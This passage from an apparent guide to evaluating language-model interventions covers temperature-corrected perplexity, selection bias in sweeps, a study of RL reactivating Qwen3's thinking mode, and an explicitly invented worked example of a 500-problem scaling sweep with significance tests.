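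$$\text{PPL}_T = \exp\Big(\min_{T>0} L(T)\Big),$$

where $L(T)$ is the mean loss after dividing the token scores by $T$. A loop can then no longer gain just by flattening the probabilities. The fitted temperature is only for this comparison, and the model keeps its usual temperature when it writes answers.

The corrected score was useful for choosing where to loop Qwen3-8B because it ranked the 17 placements in nearly the same order as their average benchmark accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But a lower corrected perplexity did not guarantee better answers. The search found loops that lowered it in models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, while accuracy improved clearly only at 8 billion and slightly at 32 billion. The score can rule out bad candidates with little compute, but the evaluator still has to check the remaining candidates' answers.

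### The best of twenty useless settings

As with the 16 loops mentioned earlier, reporting the best result of a sweep can turn noise into an apparent gain. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 settings with no effect, and the measured changes in accuracy are independent with a standard error of 1.3 points. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best setting should appear to gain

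$$1.87 \times 1.3 \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

There is also a 40% chance that at least one of them will show a gain that is significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. With 100 settings, the expected best gain rises to 3.3 points.

Similarity between neighbouring settings reduces this inflation, but a shared baseline can increase it. If the original model scores low by chance in its only run, every setting will look better than it is. Running the original model several times reduces this problem.

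The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one half of the items and score only that setting on the other half. Versions of a problem that share a template have to stay in the same half. When there are few items, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. Shafran and Geva had only 16 text openings to compare 14 steering strengths, so they divided the openings into five groups for cross-validation, which means choosing the strength on four groups, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every group has served as the test.

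*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* avoids part of the selection problem. The researchers tried all candidate loop positions on WinoGrande, chose the best for each model, and kept it for the other benchmarks. In Gemma 2 2B, looping layers 10 to 13 gave the 0.78-point gain on WinoGrande shown earlier, or about ten more correct answers out of nearly 1,300. That gain is not good evidence, because the researchers chose those layers for their WinoGrande score. The other benchmarks are a fairer test, and across the three models the averaged loop raised 9 of the 14 remaining scores, lowered 4, and left one unchanged.

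### An exploratory sweep and a planned test

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both an exploratory sweep and a test planned in advance. The study used Qwen3 models, which can write a long chain of thought before answering or answer in a shorter non-thinking mode. Reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode raised the 8B model's accuracy from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems. The researchers suspected that training had mostly reactivated the model's existing thinking mode.

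They scaled the change in the weights:

$$W = W_0 + c\,\Delta W.$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model and $\Delta W$ is the change from training, so $c = 0$ gives the original and $c = 1$ gives the trained model. With larger values of $c$, accuracy reached up to 72%, close to the 74% the original model achieved in thinking mode. In up to 51% of responses, the scaled model also wrote the marker that normally closes a block of thinking, although the prompt had already closed that block. The original model wrote the marker in none of its 1,260 non-thinking responses.

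Zhu and colleagues tried the scaling factors on the same 90 problems they used to report accuracy, in an experiment they call exploratory. With two responses per problem, the standard error of a score near 70% is roughly 3 to 5 points. Choosing the highest-scoring factor could easily account for a few points of the result, but not for a rise from 43% to 72%. It would also make a scaled model more likely to beat thinking mode, yet they observed none that did. Even so, 90 problems are too few to establish that thinking mode sets an exact ceiling.

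The researchers made the important choices for their main activation test before seeing any AIME results. They used training prompts to find, at each layer, eight directions that separated thinking from non-thinking mode. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. They also copied the trained model's values along those directions into the original model. As controls, they used eight random directions and the eight directions along which normal activations vary most.

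| Directions exchanged | Share of training gain removed | Share transferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Those separating the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Those with the most normal variation | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

The high-variation control mattered because exchanging other heavily used directions also removed 22% of the gain. With only random directions as a control, the whole 75% would have looked specific to thinking mode. The planned comparison was between the 75% and the 22%. They differ by 21 correct responses out of 180, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. All responses finished within the 32,768-token limit, so unfinished answers cannot explain the difference.

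### A worked sweep on 500 problems

In this invented example, an evaluator scales one window's joint update and tests the model on 500 arithmetic word problems. At the first three settings in the table, nearly every response finishes and contains an answer the scorer can extract. At α = 2, only 55% of responses finish.

| α | Repetition | Answer accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy with matched noise |
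|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 74.0% | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 51.0% | 130 | 15 | 72.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.07 | 75.2% | 22 | 28 | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 30.0% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not run |

At α = 1, the modified code gives the same marks as the original model on every problem. This is evidence that the code works at its neutral setting, and it provides the baseline of 370 correct answers. It does not show what the window does.

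At α = 0.5, the model loses 115 correct answers while its repetition score stays the same. McNemar's test gives $z \approx 9.5$, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With noise of the same size, the model loses only ten correct answers. The evaluator can conclude that the window's normal update helps the model solve these problems, and that the repetition check did not detect the damage. The result does not show that the window performs addition, because the window might instead help the model read the question or keep track of quantities. Testing bare sums and scaling other windows would help distinguish these possibilities.

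At α = 1.25, the model gains six answers, or 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.0, and the model with matched noise is four answers behind. These results support neither a claim of better reasoning nor one of equivalence within 2 points. If the true gain were 1.2 points and 10% of items flipped, the evaluator would need about 5,400 new problems for an 80% chance of detecting it.

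At α = 2, the high repetition and low finish rate show that the model is badly disrupted. It answers 150 problems correctly, finishes 125 without a correct answer, and leaves 225 unfinished. The totals alone don't establish that the 125 errors reflect lost reasoning, because those problems could all be among the 130 that the original model got wrong. The evaluator has to compare both models on the 275 problems that the changed model finished, then use budget forcing on both models to get answers to the other 225.
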